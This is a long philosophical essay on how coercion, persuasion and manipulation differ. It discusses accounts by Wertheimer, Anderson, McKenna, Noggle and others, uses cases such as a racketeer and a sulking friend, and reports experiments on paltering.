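Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) is the most influential account that uses a moral baseline. His test has two parts. First, the proposal must be wrongful, meaning that the influencer says he will make the target worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating her rights. Second, the target must have no reasonable choice except to give in.

The racketeer's threat meets the first part of the test, since he has no right to wreck anyone's stock. It meets the second only if the shopkeeper has no good alternative, such as going to a police force that would protect her. If he threatened only to turn her shop sign round, the threat would still be wrongful, but she could reasonably refuse.

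The second part also depends on what the influencer demands. In Kiener's example, someone whose flowers will be trampled unless he kills a person is not entitled to give in. He may be entitled to give in if he will lose an arm unless he damages a car.

An employer who says "Sleep with me or I will fire you" is coercing his employee, but one who says "Do your job or I will fire you" seems not to be. Both threaten the same loss, and the employee may need the money just as badly in both cases. The first part of Wertheimer's account explains the difference, because only the first employer is acting wrongfully.

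The objection is that this builds a moral verdict into the word. A robber may say "Give me the money or I will shoot", and a police officer may say "Drop the gun or I will shoot". It seems natural to say that both use coercion and that the officer's is justified. If coercion must be wrongful, that description is a contradiction. Allen Wood's complaint about moralised definitions also applies, since we could no longer give "it was coercion" as our reason for condemning a threat.

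Kiener describes a weaker version of the moral requirement, on which the threatened act need only be of a kind that normally wrongs people. Shooting someone normally does, so the officer can coerce the gunman without wronging him. Blackmail needs a different adjustment because the threatened act may be legitimate, as when someone threatens to report a crime unless the criminal joins a medical trial. Some theorists say that this proposal is wrongful anyway, because reporting the crime has no proper connection with the trial. Both changes help with these cases, but each makes the definition depend on a further moral judgement that people may dispute.

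Much of the disagreement is about what we need the word for. A threat to break someone's window may be a wrongful interference with her, but it would hardly excuse her for killing a person, and it may not be serious enough to invalidate her consent to a contract. Some theorists conclude that no single concept of coercion fits all these purposes. People who define coercion without moral terms often admit that they cannot directly explain when it excuses wrongdoing or invalidates consent, which are also the questions courts ask about duress. But the non-moral definition seems better for describing what somebody did, because it lets us say that the officer coerced the gunman and then ask whether he should have.

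### Can an offer coerce?

David Zimmerman argues that some offers are coercive, contrary to the usual view that only threats coerce because offers add to what people can do. He imagines a destitute person on an island whose only chance of work is a job that pays barely enough to live on. The job is an improvement if the employer just happens to be there. But if the employer has been preventing anyone from building boats to leave and find better work, Zimmerman thinks the offer is coercive, because it should be compared with what the worker's situation would be without that interference.

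This also helps with the case of the racketeer who has been wrecking stock for a year. Even if his Monday proposal is technically an offer, he is why the shopkeeper's profits are so low. The security firm is not responsible for the vandals, so those grounds do not make its offer coercive.

Joel Feinberg describes a rich man who offers to pay for a poor woman's child to have life-saving treatment if she has sex with him. The man did not cause the illness or the poverty, but Feinberg counts the offer as coercive because she must either comply or suffer an unacceptable consequence. Zimmerman would call such an offer exploitation if the man had no part in creating her situation.

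The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that the dispute with Zimmerman may be mostly verbal. In the island case, the coercion seems to lie in stopping the boats, and the employer profits from it through the low wage. That description is clearer than "coercive offer" because it identifies the act to object to. But it does not settle Feinberg's case, where there is no earlier act to blame. Joan McGregor would look instead at bargaining power. On her account, a stronger party can coerce a weaker one by taking advantage of the weaker party's dependence on him to avoid some serious evil.

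Feinberg's account relies on how much pressure the target feels, so it needs no baseline, but it has difficulty distinguishing the two shopkeepers. Each stands to lose $500 a week by not paying, so the pressure on them should be about the same. Feinberg also requires the coercer to have actively taken control of the target's options, which would exclude the security firm. But he seems to relax this requirement for the rich man, who controls nothing except his own money. His account also implies that someone with a terrible fear of being patted on the back could be coerced by the threat of a pat.

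### The power to enforce

Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, argues that almost everyone since Nozick has been wrong to identify coercion by how a threat changes the advantages and disadvantages that the target sees. He calls this the "pressure approach". His alternative, the "enforcement approach", is closer to the older view. A coercer creates or exploits a large difference in power, and uses it to determine what another person will do or, more often, will not do. The relevant power is the ability to use force or violence, or to threaten them credibly. His central examples include police officers, robbers and Mafiosi.

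Anderson's account makes direct force an obvious case of coercion instead of an exception. Handcuffing someone and threatening to handcuff him are two ways of using the same power. The account also covers threats that people no longer make out loud. On a street where everyone knows the racketeer, shopkeepers may pay before he asks, and others may never think of opening a shop there. Nozick's conditions require that the target gave up a particular action because of the threat, and on such a street it may be impossible to say which action that was. Anderson can still say that the racketeer coerces the whole street.

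The enforcement approach also explains why the baseline causes so much trouble. Anderson thinks the question of a baseline arises because theorists look at costs and benefits and neglect what the influencer is threatening and how he became able to threaten it. The racketeer can wreck the shop, while the security firm can only stay away. We can see that difference without knowing either shopkeeper's profits. Offers generally don't use the power to disable or hurt people, so we can tell that most of them aren't coercive without comparing them to a baseline.

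If coercion requires enforcement, some familiar examples may no longer count. Writers who take the pressure approach routinely include a dry cleaner who won't return a customer's clothes unless she pays an unjust extra $10. Unless he can stop her from acting, this looks more like sharp practice than enforcement. Excluding the case seems acceptable to me in ordinary English only if we are prepared to say that he extorted the money without coercing her, and many people would say he did both.

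Bluffing is another difficulty for the enforcement approach. A robber with a realistic toy gun meets Nozick's conditions because his victim believes him, but he has no power to enforce his threat. Anderson allows coercers to draw on an existing difference in power between two kinds of people. A toy gun works only because other robbers carry real ones, but this robber merely looks like one of them. The enforcement approach seems right about why threats work in general, but less convincing as a definition that covers every case.

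### The friend who threatens to sulk

Irving's threat to sulk or end the friendship if Tonya does Y is a good test of where coercion ends and manipulation begins. He wants to keep her from doing Y, he credibly claims that doing it will have an unpleasant consequence, and she gives it up partly to avoid that consequence. The case meets all six of Nozick's simplified conditions. Yet most people would hesitate to say that a sulky friend had coerced anyone, and Anderson excludes "mere disapproval, emotional manipulation, or wheedling" from his encyclopedia entry by stipulation.

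Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that manipulation, "unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options", and instead perverts the way she reaches decisions or forms preferences. This distinction fits the racketeer, who changes the shopkeeper's options, and Iago, who changes Othello's beliefs. It fits Irving less well. His threat takes away one of Tonya's options, so Raz's distinction implies that he is coercing her and not manipulating her.

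On Feinberg's spectrum of force, the difference is one of degree. *Coercion, compulsion, force* (2026), another course handout, explains the upper end of the spectrum. Compulsion proper moves the target's body and leaves her no alternative, as when Irving carries Tonya to the car. She can resist compulsive pressure, but only with great difficulty or sacrifice. Coercion proper uses a threat to rule out the alternative and makes her choose. Below these come coercive pressure and then manipulation, which counts here as pressure short of coercion. Only techniques in the forcing part of the spectrum make the target's action less voluntary.

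The same words from Irving can fall at different points on this spectrum. If he means to be bad company for an evening, Tonya can put up with it. But if she lives in his spare room and has nowhere else to go, the end of the friendship could mean losing her home. This difference fits Serena Olsaretti's definition of a forced choice, on which people are forced to do something if they do it because they have no acceptable alternative, and an objective list of needs determines what is acceptable. Losing her home would threaten Tonya's basic needs, but an evening of bad company would not.

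The milder threat may still be harmful. Stephen White argues that someone who makes a conditional threat gives the target responsibility for whether he carries it out, which she often shouldn't have to bear. Irving may have the right to end the friendship, but he has no right to make its survival depend on Tonya's choice about Y. This explains why emotional blackmail can be wrong even if we don't call it coercion.

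### The features that matter

The removal of options matters most of the seven features, but the option removed is usually a combination. The shopkeeper can still refuse to pay or protect her stock, but she can no longer do both. On the standard view, the threat counts as coercion only if it also leaves her no acceptable option except doing as the racketeer says. Threats work through pressure, but pressure alone isn't enough for coercion, because the security firm's shopkeeper feels it too.

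A threat also requires awareness from its target and intention from the person making it. The shopkeeper has to know what the racketeer will do if she refuses, or she has no reason to pay him. Direct force does not require the target's awareness, since someone can lock a sleeping person in a room. Nozick and Anderson both treat coercion as something a person does on purpose. Almost all theorists agree that circumstances alone cannot coerce, even when a storm leaves the shopkeeper with no acceptable alternative to closing.

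Coercion depends much less on accuracy. A bluff can coerce, and so can a threat a racketeer intends to carry out. It also doesn't matter whose interests the influence serves. John Stuart Mill argued that nobody should compel an adult for his own good, and the argument would have no point if coercion always served the coercer.

Whether coercion works through reasons is harder to answer. The racketeer gives the shopkeeper a good reason to pay, and she may weigh it calmly and decide correctly. But he created that reason to make her pay, and it has no bearing on whether his "protection" would be worth buying if he left her alone. By contrast, an employer who warns his workers that the factory will close is telling them of a reason they already had, even if they did not know it.

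## Persuasion and the appeal to reasons

An employer who tells his workers that the factory will close gives them a reason to look for other jobs and leaves the decision to them. If he hopes to convince them, most philosophers would call this persuasion, and many use the word only for this kind of influence. Psychologists and communication researchers use it more broadly, for nearly any deliberate change of attitude through a message, whether or not the message gives a reason.

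### The broad sense

The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe defines persuasion as a "successful intentional effort" to influence someone's mental state through communication, when that person has "some measure of freedom". McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, takes this definition as representative. If Irving tries to change Tonya's mind about X and fails, he has only tried to persuade her. If she overhears him praising X to somebody else and comes to approve of it, he has changed her mind without persuading her, because he didn't intend to. McKenna adds that the change must be in the direction the persuader wanted, so Irving has not persuaded Tonya if his praise puts her off X.

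The freedom condition excludes coercion. McKenna thinks it also excludes manipulation and indoctrination, but requiring only "some measure of freedom" may be too weak to do that. The shopkeeper has little freedom to refuse the racketeer, whereas someone who believes a lie can still do as she likes. Whether lying can be persuasion in the broad sense therefore depends on what freedom means, and McKenna says he has no theory of freedom.

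Philosophers usually think of persuasion as changing what someone believes or intends. Psychologists study attitudes, which are roughly how favourably people evaluate something. An attitude can rest on beliefs, feelings or behaviour, and a persuader could try to change it through any of these. In McKenna's example, he may like his car because it is reliable, because driving it makes him happy, or because he uses it to get to the mountains.

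Advertisements for Marlboro cigarettes that showed a rugged cowboy are persuasion in O'Keefe's broad sense but not in the narrow one. The company used pictures to try to make people prefer its brand, but left them free to buy another brand or none. The advertisements persuaded anyone who came to prefer Marlboro because of the cowboy. They aren't persuasion in the narrow sense because the cowboy's vigour is no evidence that the cigarettes are worth smoking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the campaign as an example of the misleading associations that critics of advertising complain about. But an advertisement that gives no reasons isn't necessarily manipulative, and the philosopher Robert Arrington argues that advertising very seldom manipulates anyone.

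Psychologists have good reason to use the word broadly, because they want to explain changes of attitude that happen with and without much thought. The elaboration likelihood model, developed by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, predicts which kind will occur from how motivated and how likely someone is to assess the merits of an issue. Someone who cares about a policy, or expects to have to justify her view of it, will tend to think the arguments through, while someone who doesn't care may just support whatever her party supports. Psychologists count both as persuasion, so an experiment can show that a message persuaded people without showing that its reasons had any effect. This matters when interpreting tests of persuasive AI.

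### What rational persuasion requires

McKenna also discusses a definition of rational persuasion by Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas. Suppose Irving wants Tonya to support higher taxes. He rationally persuades her if he gets her to support them solely by giving her reasons, and she changes her mind because she recognises at least some of those reasons. He must also intend all of this. If his arguments only prompt her to do her own research, and she finds different reasons that convince her, he has changed her mind but has not rationally persuaded her.

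Tonya must also be able to assess the reasons. If Irving shows her a page of equations that she can't follow, she may sensibly trust his conclusion, but the equations have not convinced her. And her response should depend on how good the reasons are. If she would have accepted any argument for higher taxes because her party favours them, the quality of Irving's argument made no difference. A rough test is whether a much worse argument would have convinced her less.

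This last requirement is partly outside Irving's control. He can choose what to tell Tonya, but she may change her mind irrationally, giving even a careful argument more weight than it deserves because it suits her values. McKenna therefore separates the kind of persuasion someone attempts from the rationality of the resulting change. Conversely, a message that doesn't look like an argument can produce a rational change of mind.

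His example of the second is a video that shows the horrors of factory farming with very little narration. Amelia Godber and Gloria Origgi distinguish persuading people by directly offering facts and reasons from persuading them by appealing to emotions or identities. On their distinction, the video looks non-rational. But it seems to give viewers reasons to think factory farming is wrong, even though nobody states them, since a viewer who changes her mind because of what happens to the animals is responding to what matters.

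McKenna says much the same about framing. The legal scholar Dan Kahan recommends presenting climate change to conservatives as an opportunity for businesses to innovate. McKenna thinks that someone who takes the problem more seriously as a result is being rational, because the framing has removed an obstacle that kept her from appreciating the evidence. This is plausible if she then considers the evidence, but less so if she just likes the idea of new businesses, since she might have responded the same way to a problem that did not exist.

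### Reasons the persuader shares

The political theorist Keith Dowding sets stricter conditions for persuasion, as an ideal for deliberative democracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his conditions allow persuaders to appeal only to reasons they accept and emotions they share. A politician who thinks a crime wave is imaginary may not use it to frighten voters, but one who is angry about an injustice may try to make others angry too.

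The conditions seem too strict in some cases. Suppose an atheist tells a Christian neighbour that her faith gives her a reason to take in refugees. He does not accept the reason himself, and says so. She can assess his argument at least as well as he can, and he hasn't misled her about anything. He certainly seems to be trying to persuade her rationally.

In other cases the conditions are too weak. A fanatic may sincerely accept terrible reasons and share every fear he spreads. A speaker with five reasons for a policy may also mention only the one his audience will like, even if it barely affected his own decision. Dowding's conditions test whether the speaker is sincere, not whether his reasons are good, so they work better as an addition to the other requirements than as a replacement.

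### When an appeal to emotion is legitimate

Graphic warnings about smoking are a hard case because they can work without telling anyone anything new. Suppose a smoker already knows that cigarettes cause lung cancer. A photograph of a diseased lung gives her no further evidence, but it frightens her into quitting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts such warnings as a non-rational influence that is not obviously manipulative.

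The warning photograph resembles the Marlboro advertisement, since both use a picture to change how people feel about smoking. One difference is that smoking is dangerous, so the fear is warranted and the glamour is not. A smoker who knows the statistics may still give them too little weight when she decides whether to light another cigarette, and the photograph can correct that. A defender of the warning could therefore say that it helps her respond to a reason not to smoke that she already has.

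However, the same photograph might put people off carrots if it were printed on the bag. Disgust can work whether or not the product is harmful, so the smoker's reaction may not depend on how good her reasons are. If she would stop worrying on learning that cigarettes were safe, her fear depends on the facts as it should. If she would still feel sick at the sight of the packet, the warning has worked more like conditioning, even though it has done her good.

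Under Dowding's conditions, oddly, an official who fears lung cancer may use the photograph but a colleague who smokes happily may not, although the packet and its effect on smokers would be identical. The colleague might be a hypocrite, but that hardly seems to affect whether the warning persuades people rationally.

An appeal to the Golden Rule also works through feeling. Suppose Tonya is about to repeat a friend's secret at a party, and Irving asks how she would like it if somebody repeated hers. She imagines it, feels embarrassed and keeps the secret, though Irving has told her no new facts. According to the encyclopedia, it is hard to believe that all such appeals are manipulative, even when they have more to do with feelings than facts.

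This case is closer to rational persuasion than the photograph case is, because the imagined embarrassment is evidence of how the friend would feel. Tonya can also reject the appeal for a good reason, since she may find that she wouldn't mind or know that her friend tells everyone the secret anyway. The method can still mislead her, as other evidence can, if the friend is much more or less sensitive than she is, but Irving can correct the mistake by telling her more about the friend.

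Attempts to define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason can treat some emotional appeals as rational, but the encyclopedia objects that this does not show which ones are. The two cases suggest at least a partial answer: the emotion should suit the facts, and it should change if the target learns that the facts are different.

### Misleading people with the truth

A speaker can also use true statements to create a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) calls this "paltering". It differs from lying, which uses false statements, and from staying silent about something the other person has got wrong. The paper's opening example is President Bill Clinton's claim in January 1998 that "there is not a sexual relationship" with Monica Lewinsky. The relationship had ended months earlier, so the present tense made the claim true.

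In one of their experiments, 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land worth $36–44 million for residential development but more than $60 million for commercial development. The buyers were working for the researchers. Each seller asked, face to face, whether the buyer planned a commercial development. All the buyers did, but only some admitted it. Others falsely said they planned to build homes, and the rest paltered, for instance by saying they had only ever developed residential property. The sellers then wrote down the lowest price they would accept, knowing that a higher sale price would earn them a larger bonus.

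| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price accepted | Buyer's honesty, rated after the truth came out (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.64 million | 5.99 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.46 million | 2.98 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.23 million | 2.32 |

Paltering lowered the price by $7.18 million and lying by $8.41 million. The difference was not statistically significant, though an experiment with 80 sellers in three groups could easily miss a modest one. Before the sellers learned the truth, they trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally.

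People seem to find paltering easier to justify than lying. In an online experiment, Rogers and colleagues asked 550 people to imagine selling a used car that had twice failed to start. Each chose between admitting this to a buyer and sending a misleading message. 71% sent the message when it was true (the car had recently started in freezing weather), but only 55% did when it was a lie, although the lie gave them a better chance of a sale.

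Some caution is warranted because one of the paper's five authors is Francesca Gino. The blog Data Colada has presented what it describes as evidence of data tampering in four other papers she co-authored, all of them retracted. Gino sued the bloggers. On Many Co-Authors' *Paper #49*, a web page about who collected the data for the paltering research, three of the other four authors report that she had no part in collecting the data for these two experiments, and the fourth says he doesn't know. These are self-reports, but they give no particular reason to distrust the results.

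Paltering is awkward for Mitchell and Douglas's definition because it seems to meet all four conditions. A buyer's history of building homes is some reason to expect more homes. The seller recognises this reason and changes her mind because of it, as the buyer intended. McKenna accepts that a historian who selects only flattering facts about a favourite figure may be engaging in rational persuasion, but thinks the historian is clearly being manipulative too.

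Dowding's conditions handle the buyer's case better than the historian's. The buyer knows that he will not build homes, so he does not accept his own record as a reason for thinking that he will. The historian gives his readers a distorted picture, but he may sincerely admire his subject and accept every fact he mentions as a reason for that admiration.

To cover both cases, we could also require that the persuader not withhold facts he knows would seriously weaken his reasons. He need not disclose everything. A barrister may present only one side, because everyone expects it and the other side has a barrister too. The seller in the experiment had no such protection, and she had asked a direct question. In another experiment, Rogers and colleagues found that people judge paltering more harshly when it answers a direct question than when the speaker volunteers the misleading remark.

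### Good reasons that nobody asked for

Even an honest persuader with excellent reasons may do something wrong. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic if the persuader distrusts the listener's ability to decide, conveys this distrust, and intrudes on a choice that is hers to make. In an example that McKenna quotes, Claire is choosing between law school and graduate study in philosophy, and her father, Peter, bombards her with arguments for law school.

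Tsai's argument holds even if Peter's reasons are good. He distinguishes between the pressure that good reasons put on anyone who considers them and the pressure that Peter puts on Claire by presenting them. Claire wants to work out what matters to her, but because Peter speaks up too early and too insistently, she has to deal with her father's wishes at the same time. She may still reach a sensible conclusion, but her decision expresses less fully who she is, and Tsai counts that as a loss to her.

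McKenna adds the case of Craig, who has a chronic illness and a doctor who is enthusiastic about a particular device. The doctor's arguments are good, but the doctor does not have the illness and can say little about how the device would fit into Craig's life. He also controls which treatments Craig can get. Craig would be rational to agree, but McKenna still thinks the doctor fails to respect his autonomy.

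In reply, *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* accepts that rational persuasion can be disrespectful but explains why differently. It argues that Peter's arguments are wrong because they go against Claire's will, not because they reduce the value of her life. The two explanations lead to different conclusions if Peter has complete confidence in Claire's judgement but keeps arguing after she has asked him to stop. He shows no distrust, so this is not paternalism on Tsai's account, but it is against her will. Most people would think he should stop, which suggests that something other than distrust can make offering unwanted reasons disrespectful.

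Other writers are more sympathetic to the persuader. Bondy (2024) disputes Tsai's view and argues that rational persuasion, if paternalistic at all, is *epistemically* paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with someone's inquiry in order to improve it. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, treats engaging people in persuasion as an essential way of recognising them as rational agents. If that is right, withholding a reason can be insulting too. If Peter knows that the philosophy department is about to close but doesn't tell Claire because he thinks she couldn't cope with the news, he shows the same distrust.

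This reply limits Tsai's conclusion without refuting it. Peter should tell Claire about the department, but he needn't then spend an hour arguing for law school. Even if he persuades her rationally, he may have been wrong to try, so calling an influence "persuasion" does not show that it is permissible. Ordinary speakers may already recognise this, since Huma and colleagues found them using "persuade" for influence that someone might be held accountable for.

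### What the word implies about a case

The broad and narrow senses agree on intention but differ on several of the other six features.

| Feature | Persuasion in the broad sense | Rational persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Removes options | must leave the target some freedom | no |
| Applies pressure | sometimes | not as the means of influence, though pressure may accompany the reasons |
| Accurate information | not required | disputed, as paltering shows |
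| Target's awareness | not required | she must recognise the reasons but may miss the persuader's purpose |
| Works through reasons | not required | required |
| Intended | required | required |
| Interests served | anyone's | anyone's |

The last row is more controversial than it looks, because persuasion can also serve the influencer's interests. Huma and colleagues report wide agreement among scholars that manipulation, unlike persuasion, advances the influencer's own agenda. But an estate agent who honestly explains why a house is worth its price can rationally persuade a buyer and earn a commission by doing so. The commission gives the buyer a good reason to check what the agent says, but if the explanation holds up, the agent's interest in the sale doesn't weaken it.

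## Rival definitions of manipulation

An estate agent who honestly explains why a house is worth its price is not manipulating the buyer. He could manipulate her by influencing her without her noticing, bypassing her judgement, tricking her into overrating the house, or ringing her every evening until she gave in. Philosophers have based definitions of manipulation on each of these methods. Each definition fits some of the ten tactics Irving might try on Tonya much better than the rest.

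### Hidden influence

In 2019 Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as "hidden influence". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes them, this means influencing people in a way they "aren't consciously aware of" and "couldn't easily become aware of". Under the second condition, influence isn't hidden just because someone fails to pay attention. If Tonya is too tired to notice that Irving has praised the same thing three times, his praise isn't hidden, because she could easily notice it by listening.

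Gaslighting fits the definition well, since it seems to depend on concealment. The definition also explains why manipulation seems to threaten autonomy. If autonomy involves reflecting critically on what moves you, you can't exercise it over an influence you never notice.

Nagging and guilt trips are the obvious counterexamples to the view that manipulation must be hidden. A parent whose teenager nags for a new phone knows what the teenager is doing, and may still buy the phone. Some philosophers therefore say that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. Radim Belohrad thinks that manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones, as Iago does when he poses as Othello's friend. But the teenager's intention isn't hidden either. Gregory Whitfield requires only that the method make the intention obscure and deniable. That fits some guilt trips ("I only said I'd be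 alone at Christmas"), but nagging works even when the intention is obvious and undeniable.

An older version, proposed by the political theorist Alan Ware in 1981, is more flexible. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) lists its four conditions. One is that the target either doesn't know how the manipulator affects her choice or doesn't understand it. Tonya may notice that Irving is making her feel guilty without understanding why it works so well on her. But people seldom fully understand why a friend's honest advice moves them, either, so distinguishing manipulation from honest advice would depend mostly on Ware's other conditions.

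Patricia Greenspan, in *The Problem with Manipulation* (2003), describes an administrator who catches colleagues just before a class and, appearing very agitated, asks them to agree to something serious. After a while they recognize the tactic. But agitation is contagious, so he still distracts them, and Greenspan holds that to that extent he manipulates them even if they manage to refuse. The hidden-influence definition implies that he stopped manipulating them once they recognized the tactic, although his behavior didn't change.

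The defender could accept this and say that open nagging and guilt trips are faults of a different kind. But that would give "manipulation" a narrower meaning than it has in ordinary English. Muir and colleagues' survey respondents rated eliciting guilt close to the point labelled "manipulation" on the scale, but did not think it especially covert.

### Bypassing or damaging reason

Another popular idea is that manipulation bypasses the target's reason. Taken literally, this fits subliminal advertising as people commonly imagine it, where a flashed message makes viewers buy a drink before they can think about it, though the real technique is almost certainly much weaker. But it excludes all ten of Irving's tactics, because Tonya still deliberates in some way under each.

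On a weaker version, a manipulator bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, treats this as the dominant view and argues that it is false. He presents a series of cases, each forcing a defender to loosen the definition further.

In one example, a presidential candidate named Jones quotes Scripture to religious conservatives, although he is very sceptical about God. The voters conclude that he is like them and vote for him. Jones's plan depends on their drawing that conclusion, so he has not bypassed their reasoning. But he has led them to reason from a false belief, so someone who defines manipulation as bypassing or subverting reasoning can say that he subverted theirs.

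The definition of subversion must cover both putting someone into a state in which she can't think properly and exploiting existing flaws in her reasoning. Officials do the first when they frighten the public before introducing a security bill. In Gorin's next case, a doctor does the second. His ninety-year-old patient wants an expensive treatment that he has already decided not to give her. He could tell her that 90% of patients survive it, but instead he tells her that 10% do not, and she decides that it is too risky. He has exploited her tendency to respond differently to the same figure in different words, without upsetting or confusing her.

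Gorin's next example is Candidate Green, who is running for president only to cut greenhouse gases. She knows that she can't win with this as her central policy, so she finds out from polling experts what voters want, adopts those policies and argues for them persuasively. She wins, and once in office she aggressively pursues environmental policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin thinks that Green manipulated the voters even if the popular policies were the right ones, in which case the voters had good reasons to support them and acted on those reasons. If Gorin is right, it is possible to manipulate people using only good reasons.

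This is less decisive than it looks, because Green's voters did not know which policy mattered most to her, and many would presumably have voted differently if they had. The paltering buyer also relied on good reasoning from incomplete information when he truthfully told the landowner about his record of building homes. A defender of the view Gorin attacks could say that withholding Green's main priority from the voters damaged their ability to respond to their reasons.

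Gorin has another example that avoids this reply. A man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months' time, so he gives you sensible advice and sound arguments until you trust him. Just before the two months are up, he has to leave the country for good, and he never tells the lie. You had good reason to trust him throughout, since everything he told you was true and he didn't deceive you in any other way. Gorin thinks that if you later read the man's journal, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you all along. It seems at least as natural to say that he was preparing to manipulate you and never got the chance.

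Massimo Renzo (2025) accepts that manipulators work through people's reasoning instead of bypassing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a manipulator deliberately uses people's ability to decide and act for themselves to make them respond less well to their reasons. People respond less well when they fail to do what they have reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason. Jones fits this description, since he uses his voters' ability to draw conclusions to get them to vote based on a bad reason. Green fits less easily. If her voters backed the right policies because those policies were right, they did not fall short in either way, unless her hidden priorities also gave them a reason to vote against her.

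Gorin himself proposes that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Green's campaign didn't track them, since she would have argued just as persuasively for different policies if the polls had been different. But a barrister's speech also depends on which side has hired him, and we don't say he is manipulating the jury merely because he would have argued the opposite for another client. The jury knows this about barristers, whereas Green's voters thought she believed in her policies. So the proposal seems to need to include the idea of a hidden intention.

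A definition of manipulation as undermining a person's response to her reasons must also specify which reasons count. Suppose Tonya has promised to visit a sick aunt but needs the evening to prepare for an interview, and Irving plays on her feelings until she visits her aunt. He may have improved her response to her moral reasons and damaged her response to her prudential ones. Unless the definition specifies which kind matters, it doesn't settle whether he manipulated her.

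### Trickery

The simplest trickery account equates manipulation with deception. The political theorist Robert Goodin defined it in 1980 as power exercised deceptively and against the target's "putative will", meaning what she would otherwise have decided. Noggle tests this definition against the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 American presidential election, which showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion and hinted that Barry Goldwater would start a war. Many people consider it a classic case of manipulation, but Noggle finds it hard to see what was deceptive about its appeal to fear. A voter could know all the facts about Goldwater and still come away more frightened than the facts warranted.

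Later versions therefore extend trickery to include giving people bad reasons and inducing inappropriate feelings. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator offers people "bad reasons, disguised as good, or faulty arguments, disguised as sound", and knows that they are bad. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. In his view, we should believe what is true and attend to what is relevant. Our desires should match our judgement of what we have most reason to do, and our emotions should suit the situation. He defines manipulative action as "the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions to violate these norms".

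The extra levers cover cases in which nobody offers any reasons. When Satan reminds Christ, who is fasting, that he is hungry and could turn the stones into bread, everything Satan says is true, but he is trying to produce a desire stronger than Christ's judgement that he should fast. In another of Noggle's examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul, and some disappointment is appropriate. But Paul, who dislikes Mary, tries to make Peter angry with her, which the facts don't justify.

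Noggle's definition also helps with emotional appeals, because he does not treat any technique as manipulative in itself. Someone who describes starving children in vivid detail may be trying to get a listener to give their suffering the weight it deserves. Noggle calls that moral persuasion, even though it works on feelings. The same description would be manipulative if the speaker used it to distract the listener from something more relevant, because the speaker would then be moving the lever away from its ideal setting.

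#### Whose standards?

People disagree about which settings are ideal, so a definition has to specify whose opinion counts. Noggle chooses the manipulator's, for two reasons. First, lying works the same way, since a liar asserts what he himself doesn't believe, whether or not it is true. Second, if manipulation depended on which settings are in fact ideal, people could manipulate without being able to know it, and forbidding it would be pointless.

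Noggle's definition has an awkward result. Suppose two politicians frighten the same crowd about immigrants with the same speech. One is a sincere racist who thinks the fear is appropriate, and the other is a cynic who knows it isn't. Under the definition, only the cynic acts manipulatively. Noggle accepts this, and adds that the sincere racist may be the worse of the two. He says much the same about children who sulk because they honestly think their wishes matter more than anyone else's. They are selfish, but he thinks accusing them of manipulation makes no more sense than calling someone a liar for sincerely preaching that the earth is flat.

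Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, under which both politicians manipulate the crowd if the fear is in fact unwarranted. But that standard seems to imply that a friend who frightens you in good faith about an imaginary danger has manipulated you too. Anne Barnhill thinks our use of the word is inconsistent on this point.

Part of the inconsistency may come from asking two different questions, whether someone *acted* manipulatively and whether someone *was* manipulated. Noggle treats the first as basic and sets the second aside. Anyone judging the politicians will want to know what they believed, but a listener in the crowd ends up with the same unjustified fear whatever they believed, and might reasonably say that both manipulated her. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's approach "influencer-centered". It seems better suited to blaming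 influencers than to describing what happened to the people they influenced.

Noggle's definition is also hard for an observer to apply. To decide whether Smith is manipulating Jones by making him angry, we would have to know how angry Smith thinks Jones ought to be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and what effect Smith expects to have. Noggle concludes that we would do better to encourage people to examine their own intentions than to try to punish manipulation.

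#### Cases that trickery leaves out

Mills's definition needs at least one correction. In an example from Gorin, Jacques believes that life would not be worth living if there were no God. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, presents him with the best arguments for atheism, and Jacques kills himself. James never disguised a bad reason as a good one, because Jacques had connected atheism with suicide long before. Gorin suggests adding that a manipulator may also exploit a mistake the target is already making.

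He thinks that kindly manipulation is a more serious problem for Noggle. A manipulator who wants the target to do what he thinks she has good reason to do may not be trying to make her fall short of any ideal. Noggle could answer that the means can be faulty even when the end is good. For example, Irving might exaggerate the dangers of going back to an abusive partner, giving Tonya a false belief so that she makes the right choice. Barnhill's version of the definition adds that the target falls short in ways that are typically, or in the circumstances probably, against her interests. The word "typically" allows for some manipulation that happens to benefit the target.

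Threats are harder to explain as trickery. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk imagines Mark, a terrible cook, telling his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. She may be right to believe him, and her alarm is appropriate. If she eats the lunch to keep him safe, it isn't clear which of her beliefs, desires or emotions is faulty.

Noggle did explain milder cases. Hansel and Gretel have agreed to take turns choosing a restaurant, and on Gretel's turn Hansel sulks, hoping she will feel sorry for him and give his preference more weight than it should have. This is trickery in the extended sense because it makes his preference seem more important than it is. But a threat of self-harm really is important, so Carola doesn't overrate it by taking it seriously.

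### Pressure short of coercion

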